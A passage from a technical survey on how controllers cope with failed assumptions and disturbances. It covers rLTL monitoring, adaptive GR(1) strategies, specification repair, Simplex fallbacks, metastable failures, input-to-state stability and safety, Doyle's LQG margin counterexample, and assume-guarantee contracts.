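A controller can rarely tolerate violations without any loss. Bloem and colleagues explain that engineers usually add an assumption only when they can't meet the guarantees without it. Sometimes a few violations are harmless, as with the delivery robot. For the arbiter, even one simultaneous request forces an error, so the designer can ask only for a low error ratio.

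Even a finite error ratio may be impossible if the damage is permanent. Suppose Alice's specification says that the jug must be whole at every step. One drop then causes an error at every later step, so no k is large enough. Alice avoids the risk if she can fetch the water herself, but if she has to send her younger brother, no strategy will help until someone changes the specification or buys a metal jug.

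In the games described here, if the search finds no winning strategy for the controller at the requested level of tolerance, the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller. The designer can then lower the number of tolerated violations, drop a guarantee, or give the controller more options, for example by moving the pier robot's charger to lane 3.

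## What can a running system do once an assumption has failed?

Most controllers have to detect a failed assumption before they can change their behaviour, because they can't easily tolerate violations. An exception is a robot built to survive two slips, which doesn't have to detect the first one.

A monitor can report a broken safety assumption almost at once if the sensors are accurate enough. It can't do the same for a liveness assumption, such as that a door will eventually open, because a door that has been shut for a month may still open later.

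### Partial verdicts

Robust LTL (rLTL), which has five degrees of truth, avoids part of this problem. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) construct monitors that output one symbol for each of the four digits of a formula's value. The symbol is 0 or 1 if every possible continuation gives the digit that value, and "?" otherwise.

One example is a drone that should always fly stably. Before take-off, the monitor's output is ????. A shaky take-off changes it to 0???, because "always stable" is now false. When the drone steadies, the output becomes 0??1, because the drone has been stable at least once. An ordinary LTL monitor would return "false" at the first wobble, and its output would stay the same after the drone recovered.

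The two question marks in the middle stay forever, because they stand for "stable from some moment on" and "stable again and again", which both depend on the infinite future.

For 44% of the formulas in an earlier experiment by other researchers, an LTL monitor could get into a state from which it would never reach a verdict. Mascle and colleagues found that all of these formulas were monitorable in rLTL. But they call a formula monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would leave at least one digit of the monitor's output settled. For "the door opens again and again", the first opening settles the last digit. The output then stays at ???1 even if the door jams the next day.

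### When the environment plays badly

The adaptive strategies in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* exploit mistakes by an environment that is less hostile than the worst case. In the paper's example, a condition p should always hold, but against an environment that plays perfectly, the controller can only ensure that p holds infinitely often (0011). If the environment makes a mistake at one particular position, the controller can reach a position where p holds from then on (0111). An ordinary winning strategy may return to the start instead, because it can still guarantee 0011 from there.

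An adaptive strategy secures the best truth value still obtainable after every possible history. The algorithm constructs one by solving a separate game for each truth value. The controller then tracks which values it can still enforce and follows the strategy for the highest. Each blunder by the opponent raises that value, which can happen at most four times. Constructing the strategy takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does.

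Some adaptive strategies also give the opponent more chances to blunder. In the example, if the controller bypasses the position where the blunder is possible, it still secures 0011 but can no longer get 0111. A "strongly adaptive" strategy makes the most of such chances, but some games don't have one.

Even an adaptive strategy assumes that the environment will be hostile from the current moment on. This is too pessimistic for the cleaning robot. A hostile environment would open each door while the robot was far away and close it as the robot approached, which real doors don't do.

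### A strategy for every set of working doors

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* drops the assumption that the environment is hostile and lets the robot learn which doors work. Before the robot starts, an algorithm computes one strategy for every subset of the assumptions. With three doors there are eight strategies, and each takes the robot to as many rooms as possible when only the doors in its subset keep opening. No strategy blocks any door, even one it doesn't rely on.

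Computing this library takes time singly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, while the straightforward way of combining robustness with not blocking the environment takes doubly exponential time. The trade-off for this speed is that the method allows early mistakes that can't be undone. If the robot enters a wing of the building that it can never leave, it only has to do as well as possible there.

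While the robot is running, a monitor keeps a score w for each door, starting at 1, and a decay rate α. At every step it applies one of two rules:

- if the door is open, set w to 1 and multiply α by a constant λ below 1;
- if the door is closed, multiply w by 1 − α.

If the door never opens again, its score falls to 0. If it keeps opening, the score decays more slowly each time and eventually stays close to 1 even between openings. The decay has to slow because the normal time between openings is unknown.

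This patience is a drawback when a reliable door breaks. The table uses the paper's experimental settings, in which α starts at 0.5 and λ is 0.9.

| Steps at which the door has been open | Score after 5 closed steps | Closed steps until the score is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 269 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | about 52,000 |

If the robot takes one step a minute and a door jams after being open for 100 steps, its score takes 36 days to fall by half. A λ closer to 1 postpones the problem, but the delay still grows exponentially with the number of steps at which the door was open.

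### Choosing a strategy at random

At each step, the robot picks a strategy from the library at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. For a non-empty set B of doors, let

u(B) = (lowest score in B) − max(highest score outside B, γ), where γ = 1/ln(3 + t)

and t is the number of steps so far. The weight of B is (1 + u)/(1 − u), and its probability is its share of the total weight. The empty set gets its weight from a separate monitor, which checks whether any door at all is open.

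Suppose two doors have scores of 0.95 and 0.10 after 100 steps. If the monitor for "any door" also has a score of 0.95, the robot uses the strategy for "only the first door works" with probability 88% and the one for "both work" with probability 11%. The other two strategies share the rest.

The term γ shrinks very slowly, so the robot keeps trying every strategy and sometimes follows one for many steps in a row. It has to do this because its route affects which doors it finds open, and some doors may open regularly only if it sticks to one strategy for a while. The paper proves that, with probability 1, the robot's choices converge to the best strategy for the doors that actually keep opening.

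The robot could also test the strategies in turn, for longer and longer periods. This would meet the specification, but the robot would keep going back to bad strategies, for longer each time.

### The assumption that replaces the old ones

The proof no longer needs every door to keep opening, but it does need a non-adversarial environment, which means two things. First, which doors keep opening must not depend on the robot's strategy, as long as the robot blocks none of them. Second, while the robot follows any one strategy, the gap between one opening and the next must have some finite limit, which the robot doesn't have to know.

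This assumption is much more plausible for doors than for a burglar or a competitor. But no finite set of observations can refute it, because any gap, however long, is compatible with some higher limit. The theorem also applies only to the long run and gives no useful bound on how many rooms the robot misses while learning.

A prototype called Grace handled all 12 benchmarks, each with two or three assumptions and at most 54 game positions. It was faster than the straightforward method on eight of them. The table shows the number of assumptions and guarantees in brackets, and its last column gives the average number of steps until the right strategy's probability rose above 99% and stayed there.

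| Benchmark | Grace | Straightforward method | Steps to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (2, 2) | 6.3 s | 2.4 s | 97 |
| Lift (3, 3) | 275 s | 390 s | 198 |
| Scheduler (2, 2) | 7.0 s | 13.4 s | 124 |
| Scheduler (3, 3) | 46 min | over 1 h | 274 |
| Dining philosophers (3, 3) | 635 s | 992 s | 218 |

The paper's printed formulas can't produce the step counts. After 274 steps, γ is still 0.18, which limits the weight of any set to about 10. At least one wrong set always has a weight of 0.7 or more, so no strategy's probability can exceed 94%. Reaching 99% would take more than 10²⁰ steps, so the prototype presumably uses different weights. The convergence theorem is unaffected by this discrepancy because the right set's weight grows without limit, though only logarithmically with time.

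### Repairing the specification

A system can also correct its specification and synthesise a new controller. The algorithm in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) takes a recorded run that violates an assumption and weakens the assumption just enough to allow that run. If no controller can then meet the guarantees, the algorithm weakens those too. It decides where to weaken them by using examples of how the environment could defeat the controller.

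A running system can weaken a rule of the form "always, if X, then Y" by adding a condition to X, adding an alternative to Y, or requiring Y only eventually. The last option helps with an arbiter that shares a data bus between two devices. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, but somebody switches it off. An earlier repair method dropped this assumption entirely and lost the guarantee that an inactive arbiter grants nobody access. Weakening "always active" to "always eventually active" keeps the guarantee, because the arbiter can wait until it is active again.

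Georgescu and colleagues mention another repair, which assumes that the arbiter is active whenever it grants access. That assumption is logically equivalent to the guarantee that an inactive arbiter grants no access, so the repair assumes what the controller was supposed to ensure.

The mine-pump example shows why weakening a rule can be better than deleting it. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never coincide, but suppose they do. Deleting the methane rule produces a controller that pumps all the time, and deleting the water rule produces one that never pumps. A better repair weakens the water rule so that it requires pumping when the water is high and there is no methane. But logic alone can't determine which rule to weaken, because the formulas don't include the fact that an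 explosion is worse than a flood.

Georgescu and colleagues tested their algorithm on five case studies and compared it with a simpler one that only deletes rules. By their criteria, the new algorithm found a better specification in all five. Its specifications kept all the original guarantees, while the simpler algorithm lost some of them in three of the cases.

For the mine pump, this success is more limited than it looks, because the repaired specification still guarantees nothing when high water and methane coincide, which is the situation that prompted the repair. In that situation, one original guarantee requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off, so any run where they coincide breaks a guarantee. A specification that keeps both guarantees can therefore be achievable only if its assumption is false on every such run.

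The search is also slow. For the mine pump, the algorithm examined 4,571 candidate specifications before settling on one. Georgescu and colleagues consider the search unsuitable for use while a system is running, and suggest predicting likely failures and preparing repairs in advance.

### How much to learn from one failure

Engineers usually prefer the weakest assumption under which a controller can achieve the guarantees, because the controller then works in the most environments. Georgescu and colleagues warn that this can overfit the assumption to the guarantees, so that the assumption describes what the controller can handle instead of how the environment behaves. They prefer the strongest assumption that allows the observed run.

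Suppose a controller's guarantees depend on a sensor never failing, and the sensor then fails on a wet night. The engineer could weaken the assumption to allow failures at night or to allow them in wet weather. The controller can keep every guarantee under either change, but not under both. If the engineer allows failures at night and the sensor later fails on a wet day, a method that can only weaken assumptions must allow failures in wet weather as well, and some guarantee must be dropped. If the first repair had allowed failures only on wet nights, the second could have extended this to all wet weather and kept every guarantee.

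The argument applies only to the next repair, though. In the meantime, the weaker assumption gives better protection, because a controller that copes with failures on any night also copes with failures on wet nights. An engineer can have both advantages by building the controller for the weaker assumption and keeping the original specification and all the recorded failures as the starting point for the next repair.

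### Switching to a simpler controller

If a system has no time to learn or repair anything, it can switch to a fallback. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and a small decision module chooses between them.

Engineers first work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe forever. The decision module regularly checks whether the complex controller could take the system out of these states before the next check. If it could, the simple controller takes over. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable states, whatever the complex controller does.

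The safe-distance rule for cars works in much the same way. Any software, even a neural network that nobody understands, may drive the rear car as long as the gap is at least d. When the gap falls below d, a simple rule takes over and brakes. The response time ρ in the formula accounts for the delay before braking starts.

Simplex removes the need to assume that the complex controller is correct, but it doesn't help if an assumption behind the simple controller fails. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s² or the road ices over, the calculated set of recoverable states is wrong, and the switch to braking may come too late.

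### Damage that outlasts its cause

A fallback can also prolong a failure. Many programs send a request again if a server doesn't answer in time, which works well when a single message gets lost. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users send 700. If an answer takes longer than a second, the user's program sends the request once more.

Now the server freezes for ten seconds. When it recovers, about 13,300 requests are waiting, including the repeats, which is more than 13 seconds of work. The server handles the oldest first, although the programs that sent them have already given up. Every new request waits more than a second, so every program sends its request twice. The server now receives 1,400 requests a second, the queue keeps growing, and no answer ever arrives in time.

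In 2021, Bronson and colleagues named this pattern a "metastable failure". They distinguish the trigger, here the ten-second freeze, from the feedback loop that keeps the failure going, and regard the loop as the real cause. The server won't recover until someone intervenes, for example by emptying the queue, switching off the repeats or turning users away.

The degradation curve for such a system jumps suddenly. A half-second freeze does no lasting damage, because every request still gets its answer in time, but a ten-second freeze causes a permanent outage. This violates the requirement from robust synthesis that finitely many environment errors never cause infinitely many system errors.

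The danger is also hard to see beforehand, because until something goes wrong, the server runs as smoothly at 700 requests a second as at 400. At 400, it would recover by itself, since even with every request repeated it would receive only 800.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis that stopped in front of dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, so drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

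The cars did have a fallback for dark traffic lights. They treat such an intersection as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a "confirmation check" first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company said they had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock in the city mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. This may explain why the streets were full, but not why a taxi would stop in the middle of an intersection.

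The confirmation checks are a likely weak point. If one traffic light fails, a car that waits briefly for a check does little harm. But a blackout across much of the city can make many cars request checks at about the same time, and any car that waits too long blocks the traffic behind it. A fallback that works for isolated failures can therefore fail when one cause produces thousands at once.

Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional power outages, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. A different kind of citywide disruption could still trigger help requests from many cars at once.

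## How do control engineers grade a guarantee by the size of a disturbance?

Disturbances act on most machines all the time. Sontag's *Nonlinear systems, Lyapunov stability, and Input to State Stability* gives three examples: a heating system responds to the weather, a pacemaker to the body's activity, and a robotic arm to whatever it touches. The assumption that there is no disturbance is always false for such machines, so control engineers prove bounds that cover disturbances of every size and loosen as the disturbance grows. These bounds also supply the δ that the design rule for temporal-logic scores uses.

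### One bound for all disturbances

Let x(t) be a system's deviation from its target at time t, and u(t) the disturbance acting on it. In 1989, the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS). A system is input-to-state stable if there are functions β and γ such that, for every starting point and every disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|u|),

where sup|u| is the largest size that the disturbance reaches.

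The β term covers the effect of the starting point. It grows with the initial deviation and fades to zero over time. The γ term covers the effect of the disturbance. Engineers call the function γ the gain; it is continuous and increasing, with γ(0) = 0. Without a disturbance, only the β term remains, so the system returns to its target from any starting point, which is the classical notion of global stability. With a disturbance, the system eventually gets within about γ(sup|u|) of the target, wherever it started.

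The simplest example is x′ = −x + u, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. Suppose x is a room's deviation from the desired temperature in degrees, time runs in hours, and u is a draught. The solution is

x(t) = e^(−t) x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) u(s) ds.

The weights e^(−(t−s)) in the integral add up to less than 1, so

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t) |x(0)| + sup|u|.

If the room starts 5 degrees too cold and the draught never exceeds half a degree per hour, the deviation after three hours is at most 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 degrees. In the long run it is at most 0.5 degrees. Halving the draught halves this long-run limit, so the guarantee weakens gracefully, in proportion to the draught.

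Other systems have a steeper gain. In x′ = −x³ + u, a constant disturbance of 0.001 pushes x to 0.1, where x³ balances it. Reducing the disturbance from 1 to 0.001 therefore reduces the deviation only tenfold, from 1 to 0.1. This guarantee is still graceful, but its curve near zero is steeper than the square root in the safe-distance example.

Engineers can rarely solve the equations of a real machine. They look instead for an energy-like function V that is zero at the target, grows with the deviation and satisfies

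V′ ≤ −a(|x|) + b(|u|)

for two increasing functions a and b. V then falls whenever the deviation is large compared with the disturbance. For the room, V = x²/2 works, because V′ = −x² + xu ≤ −x²/2 + u²/2, which is negative whenever |x| > |u|. In a lecture on the theory, Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, presents a theorem that he proved with Yuan Wang: a system is input-to-state stable if and only if such a function exists. The theorem doesn't help anyone find the function.

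Because the bound uses only the largest value of the disturbance, it can greatly overestimate the effect of a short one. If someone opens a window for a thousandth of an hour and the disturbance jumps to 100, the room's temperature changes by at most 0.1 degrees, but the γ term is 100. A variant called integral input-to-state stability replaces the maximum with a total over time, and gives 0.1 here. Sontag describes this variant as strictly weaker, which means some systems satisfy it but not the original. One example is a ship whose engine has limited thrust. It can recover from a brief shove of any strength, but a steady current stronger than the engine will carry it away for good.

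### Stable without a disturbance, unstable with one

Engineers used to check mainly that a system returns to its target when left alone. For linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, this is enough to make them input-to-state stable. For other systems it isn't. Sontag's standard counterexample is

x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u.

Without a disturbance, this is x′ = −x, which returns to zero exponentially fast. Now start at x(0) = √2 and apply the disturbance u(t) = (2t + 2)^(−1/2), which starts at 0.71 and fades to zero. The solution is

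x(t) = (2t + 2)^(1/2),

which grows without limit. To check this, write r for (2t + 2)^(1/2), so that x = r and u = 1/r. The derivative of r is 1/r. The right-hand side of the equation is −r + (r² + 1)/r = −r + r + 1/r = 1/r, so the two sides agree. At t = 49 the disturbance has fallen to 0.1 and the deviation has reached 10. At t = 4,999 they are 0.01 and 100.

A constant disturbance of 1 is worse. Starting from x = 0, the deviation becomes infinite after about 2.4 units of time.

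The equation can arise from an ordinary design method. Suppose an engineer wants to stabilise x′ = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is now the control signal. The obvious choice is u = −2x/(x² + 1), which cancels the factor x² + 1 and leaves x′ = −x. But if the actuator adds an error d to the signal, the factor multiplies that error and gives x′ = −x + (x² + 1)d, which is the counterexample with d in place of u.

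Sontag's remedy is to subtract x once more, so that the control signal is −2x/(x² + 1) − x. The system then becomes

x′ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d.

For large deviations, the new term −x³ outweighs x²d, so the system is input-to-state stable. A constant error of 1, which drove x to infinity in the original design, now moves it only to about 0.57. Sontag proved in 1989 that such a redesign is possible for any system that feedback can stabilise, if the control signal enters the equations linearly.

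The redesign needs a stronger actuator. The original control signal never exceeds 1 in magnitude, whereas the new one is about −10.2 at x = 10, and its magnitude keeps growing with x. If a motor can't deliver that much, the proof no longer applies. The theorem also covers only actuator errors, not sensor errors.

### Arbitrarily small disturbances

The factor x² + 1 might seem to be the whole problem, because it amplifies the disturbance more and more as x grows. Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, constructed systems without such a factor that fail anyway. ("GES" means globally exponentially stable: without a disturbance, the deviation shrinks exponentially from every starting point.) Their discrete-time version is the easiest to follow. At each step, two numbers change as follows:

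- x₁ becomes h(x₁x₂) · x₁;
- x₂ becomes d, the disturbance.

The function h is continuous and its absolute value never exceeds 2, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2. Without a disturbance, x₂ is zero after one step. The product x₁x₂ is then zero, so x₁ is zero after the next step. The system therefore comes to rest within two steps from any starting point.

Suppose x₁ starts at 1,000 and x₂ at 0.001, and the disturbance starts at 0.0005 and halves at each step. The product of x₁ and x₂ is 1, so x₁ doubles to 2,000. Since x₂ has halved, the product is still 1, and x₁ doubles again. After ten steps, x₁ exceeds a million and the disturbance is less than a millionth. If x₁ starts larger and x₂ proportionally smaller, the disturbance can be as small as one likes from the first step.

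Without a disturbance, the deviation in the continuous-time version is at most 9e^(−t) times its initial size, but a disturbance proportional to e^(−t) makes x₁ grow like e^t. The system's speed never exceeds twice its distance from the target, so nothing in it amplifies large deviations the way x² does. The growth is possible because nearby points can have very different velocities. As x₁ grows, the points (x₁, 1/x₁) and (x₁, 1/(2x₁)) get closer together, but their velocities differ by at least 2|x₁|, so a small disturbance can turn rapid recovery into rapid growth. If velocities differ at most in proportion to the distance between points, earlier results that Teel and Hespanha cite show that an exponentially decaying disturbance from another stable system can't drive an exponentially stable system to infinity.

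The disturbance has to keep the product at exactly the right value, which noise is unlikely to do. Astolfi (2007), in *A Remark on an Example By Teel–Hespanha With Applications to Cascaded Systems*, argues that the unstable behaviour may be non-generic and that simulations may not detect it. This is reassuring about random disturbances, but it also means simulations that show no instability can't replace the proof.

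### Errors in the model

A controller can also fail because the machine responds differently from the model its designers used. For example, if a shower tap is more sensitive than the user expects, or the hot water takes longer to arrive, each correction overshoots and the water swings between too hot and too cold.

Stability margins measure how much a real system can differ from its model before the feedback loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the real response can be stronger or weaker than the model's. The phase margin is the largest shift in the timing of an oscillation that the loop can tolerate, measured as an angle where 360° is a full cycle.

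*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) works through a loop that stays stable until the response is 3.6 times as strong as modelled. Its phase margin is 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.29 seconds. Each margin is a threshold for stability. Oscillations die out more and more slowly as the loop approaches the threshold, and continue forever once it gets there.

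Real machines usually have both errors at once. Seiler and colleagues therefore describe the error by a single complex number f, whose size is the gain error and whose angle is the phase error. A perfect model has f = 1. The symmetric disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), with |δ| < α,

where δ can be any complex number of that size. As α grows, these values of f fill a growing disk around 1.

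The disk margin of their loop is 0.46. This guarantees stability if the gain is off by a factor between 0.63 and 1.59, if the phase is off by up to 25.8°, or under any combination of the two inside the disk. The loop becomes unstable at f = 1.128 − 0.483i, on the edge of the disk, where the response is 23% too strong and 23° late. It would stay stable under either error alone, with plenty of room in the gain, but not under both together. The drone that was both late and too low had the same problem.

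Seiler and colleagues also give a more extreme example, a loop that separately tolerates phase errors up to 45° and gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1. Those margins would satisfy many engineers, but a small combination of gain and phase errors can destabilise the loop. Engineers who designed simple controllers by hand rarely produced such loops. Software that searches a large class of controllers is more likely to produce them, because it can improve both classical margins while making the loop more sensitive to combined errors.

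Whether a margin is large enough also depends on the likely size of the model's error, which varies with frequency. In measurements from many hard disk drives, a simple model matched the drives well for slow movements and poorly for fast ones. A phase margin of 45° might be enough for a slow controller, but not for one fast enough to act at the frequencies where the model is wrong.

### Good margins that disappear

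To design a linear-quadratic regulator, an engineer chooses quadratic penalties for deviations and control effort, then computes the controller that minimises their total. If the system is linear and the controller can measure its full state, this method guarantees that the loop stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, or when its phase is off by up to 60°.

Both numbers follow from how far the optimal controller keeps the loop from sustained oscillation. A loop sustains an oscillation if a signal that travels once around it is multiplied by −1 before the feedback reverses its sign, because the signal then reproduces itself. With the optimal controller, this factor stays at least 1 away from −1 at every frequency. In Seiler and colleagues' framework, a distance of at least α guarantees stability for gains between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 − α), so α = 1 gives a range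 from 1/2 to infinity. The same distance gives a phase margin whose cosine is 1/2, which is 60°.

But sensors seldom measure everything. A drone, for example, may measure its position but have to infer its speed. Engineers typically estimate the missing quantities with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines noisy measurements with predictions from the model. Feeding its estimates to the optimal controller gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, which is optimal for the combined problem if the model is exact. However, Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that this regulator has no guaranteed margins.

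Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w,
x₂′ = x₂ + m·u + w.

Here u is the control signal and w is random noise of strength σ. The sensor measures only x₁, with some noise. The number m is the actuator's real strength, which the controller takes to be 1. Let q be the penalty on deviations, and let

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

These numbers determine how strongly the controller reacts to its estimates and how strongly the filter reacts to new measurements. For the loop to be stable, two coefficients of its characteristic polynomial must be positive:

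d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The second condition requires m < 1 + 1/(df). Since f and d are both greater than 4, the system can never tolerate an actuator more than 6.25% stronger than modelled. Large enough values of q and σ make this tolerance arbitrarily small. The two conditions also limit how weak the actuator can be, and the full stability test sometimes tightens this limit.

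The table shows which values of m Doyle's system tolerates with and without the filter.

| q and σ | Controller measures both states | Controller uses estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 to ∞ | 0.92 to 1.056 |
| 9,600 | 0.02 to ∞ | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

Raising the penalty makes the controller with full measurements more tolerant, but when the controller relies on estimates, raising both numbers produces a design that fails if the actuator is 0.02% too strong. Doyle points out that engineers had often thought such changes made a design less sensitive to errors.

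The margins disappear at the step where the estimate replaces the measurement. The filter predicts what the control signal will do, and its prediction uses m = 1. If e is the difference between the true state and the estimate, and noise is left aside, then

e′ = (A − kC)e + (m − 1)Bu,

where A describes how the system moves by itself, B how the control signal acts on it, C what the sensor measures and k how strongly the filter corrects itself. If m is exactly 1, the last term vanishes and the error dies out whatever the controller does. The usual proof of stability depends on this. If m differs from 1, every control action creates a new estimation error, which changes the next control action. This second feedback loop doesn't exist in the model.

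Doyle's result shows that optimality guarantees no minimum tolerance, not that every LQG regulator is fragile, so engineers have to check the margins of each design. Doyle also suggests recovering margin by designing the filter for additional, fictitious noise. In the example, if the filter is designed for very strong noise that enters only where the control signal does, it relies less on its prediction of the control signal's effect, and most of the lost margin returns. The filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise.

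### How far into the unsafe region?

The safety version of ISS applies when a system must stay out of a forbidden region, rather than return to a target. It bounds how far a disturbance can push the system into that region.

Engineers describe the safe region with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot arm near a person, h could be the distance in metres to a protective zone around that person. The arm stays safe if it starts with h ≥ 0 and its controller ensures

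h′ ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. The arm may approach the zone, but ever more slowly, and at the boundary it may not move any closer.

Suppose a disturbance weakens this to h′ ≥ −αh − δ. Adding the constant δ/α to h gives

(h + δ/α)′ ≥ −α(h + δ/α).

The quantity in brackets starts positive and can shrink at most exponentially, so it never becomes negative, and h never falls below −δ/α. With α = 2 per second and δ = 0.1 metres per second, the arm enters the zone by at most 5 cm, however long the disturbance lasts. If δ is a tenth as large, the limit is 5 mm. If 5 cm is too much, engineers can make the zone 5 cm wider in the controller's calculations. The arm then stays out of the real zone for every δ up to 0.1, just as the rear car's extra gap allowed for slightly harder braking.

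A larger α reduces the intrusion, but it also lets the arm approach the zone faster and brake later.

In *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025) give a general definition of input-to-state safety (ISSf). At any time, the system's distance outside the safe region must be at most ρ(d), where d is the largest disturbance so far and ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0. Unlike other notions of robust safety, ISSf doesn't require engineers to specify in advance a bounded set that contains every disturbance. Lyu and colleagues also prove a converse. If a system is ISSf, its safe region is bounded, and it returns from outside to within a distance of that region that depends on the disturbance, then there must be a barrier function that proves both ISSf and this return.

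Two recent papers also use a safe region that expands with the disturbance. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) applies it to robots that work on surfaces, and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots. The humanoid controller adds a correction to an existing control signal, and the proof bounds the disturbance's effect by completing the square.

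A simple version of the calculation goes as follows. Let a be how strongly a unit of actuator force changes h, and D the size of the actuator's error. The error can lower h′ by up to |a|D. The controller adds a push in the safe direction that raises h′ by a²/k, where k is a number the designer chooses. Then

a²/k − |a|D ≥ −kD²/4,

because the difference between the two sides is the square of |a|/√k − √k·D/2. The net loss δ is therefore at most kD²/4, and the intrusion is at most kD²/(4α). With k = 0.4 and α = 2, an error of 1 allows an intrusion of 5 cm, as before, but an error of 0.1 allows only 0.5 mm. The intrusion shrinks with the square of the error, so small errors do very little harm.

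A smaller k reduces the intrusion further but requires a stronger push. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) deals with this trade-off for actuators of limited strength.

### Do safety filters have margins?

A safety filter lets any controller run a machine and changes the controller's commands only as much as a barrier function requires. Lyu and colleagues asked whether filters that are optimal for a suitable cost function inherit the gain margin of optimal controllers, which runs from one half upwards, when there are no disturbances. Whether they do depends on what happens at the boundary of the safe region.

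| At the boundary, the machine by itself moves | The original controller pushes | Tolerated gain factors |
|---|---|---|
| outwards | outwards | 1/2 to ∞ |
| outwards | inwards | 1 to ∞ |
| inwards | outwards | 1/2 to 1 |

In the middle row, the guarantee doesn't cover any weakening of the actuators, because the machine drifts towards danger and needs their full push to hold it back. In the last row, it doesn't cover any strengthening, because stronger actuators may also amplify the original controller's outward push.

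Even within these ranges, the machine is guaranteed to return to the safe region only from nearby. A large disturbance could push it too far out to return. Lyu and colleagues' improved filter tolerates every factor from one half upwards in all three cases and brings the machine back from any distance, but it requires more control effort.

### Large constants and small regions

The definition of ISS requires only that some γ exists. Engineers need the value of γ to use the bound, and its true value can be large. In x′ = −0.001x + u, a steady disturbance of 0.01 eventually causes a deviation of 10 because the system recovers slowly.

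Estimates add to the problem. For the redesigned system x′ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, a quick calculation with V = x²/2 gives a long-run bound of

|x| ≤ √((d²/2 + d⁴/8)/1.5).

For errors up to 1, the bound is 0.65 and the true worst case is 0.57. For errors up to 10, the bound is 29 and the true worst case is 9.9, so an engineer who relied on the bound would reserve about three times as much room as necessary, even though the system has only one variable and its equations are known.

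Many bounds also hold only near the target. Cai and Teel note in *Results on input-to-state stability for hybrid systems* that a continuous-time system that is stable near its target without disturbances is always *locally* input-to-state stable, meaning that the bound holds when the initial deviation and the disturbance are both small enough. Sontag's counterexample, x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u, therefore has such a bound near its target. If it starts at x = 0 and the disturbance never exceeds ε, the deviation stays below the smaller solution of ε(x² + 1) = x, as long as there is one.

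| Largest disturbance ε | Limit on the deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| more than 0.5 | none |

For small disturbances, the deviation is almost exactly proportional to the disturbance size ε. But a steady disturbance of 0.6 makes the deviation grow without bound. An engineer who had tested the system only at 0.1 and 0.3 might wrongly conclude that its performance worsens gradually and expect a deviation of about 0.6.

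The outcome also depends on where the system starts. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, it settles at 0.10 from any starting point between 0 and 9.8, but grows without bound if it starts at 10.

Even close to the target, the loss isn't always proportional to the disturbance. Cai and Teel show that if a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden jumps, is exponentially stable without disturbances, a local bound still holds when disturbances are present, but sometimes not a proportional one.

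## How do violations spread through a system built of parts?

Engineers can seldom prove a large system correct in one piece, because the number of combined states grows too fast. They usually prove something about each component and then combine the proofs. The standard method is assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) credits it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component gets a contract (A, G), which says that if its inputs satisfy the assumption A, its outputs must satisfy the guarantee G. When one component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, their proofs can be combined.

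### One broken contract

*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives an example with three components. The third assumes that the outputs of the other two, a and b, are both at most 5. It combines them into the system's output o, which must not exceed 2.

| Component | Guarantee | Observed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ 2 | a = 2 |
| 2 | b ≤ 3 | b = 7 |
| 3 | o ≤ a | o = 3 |

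If every component fulfils its contract, then o ≤ a ≤ 2. In the observed run, component 2 breaks its guarantee, which makes component 3's assumption false. Component 3 then fulfils its contract vacuously, and the system violates its limit. The paper's algorithm looks for the faulty component by working backwards from the broken system guarantee. It rules out component 3, whose assumption was false, and then checks component 2.

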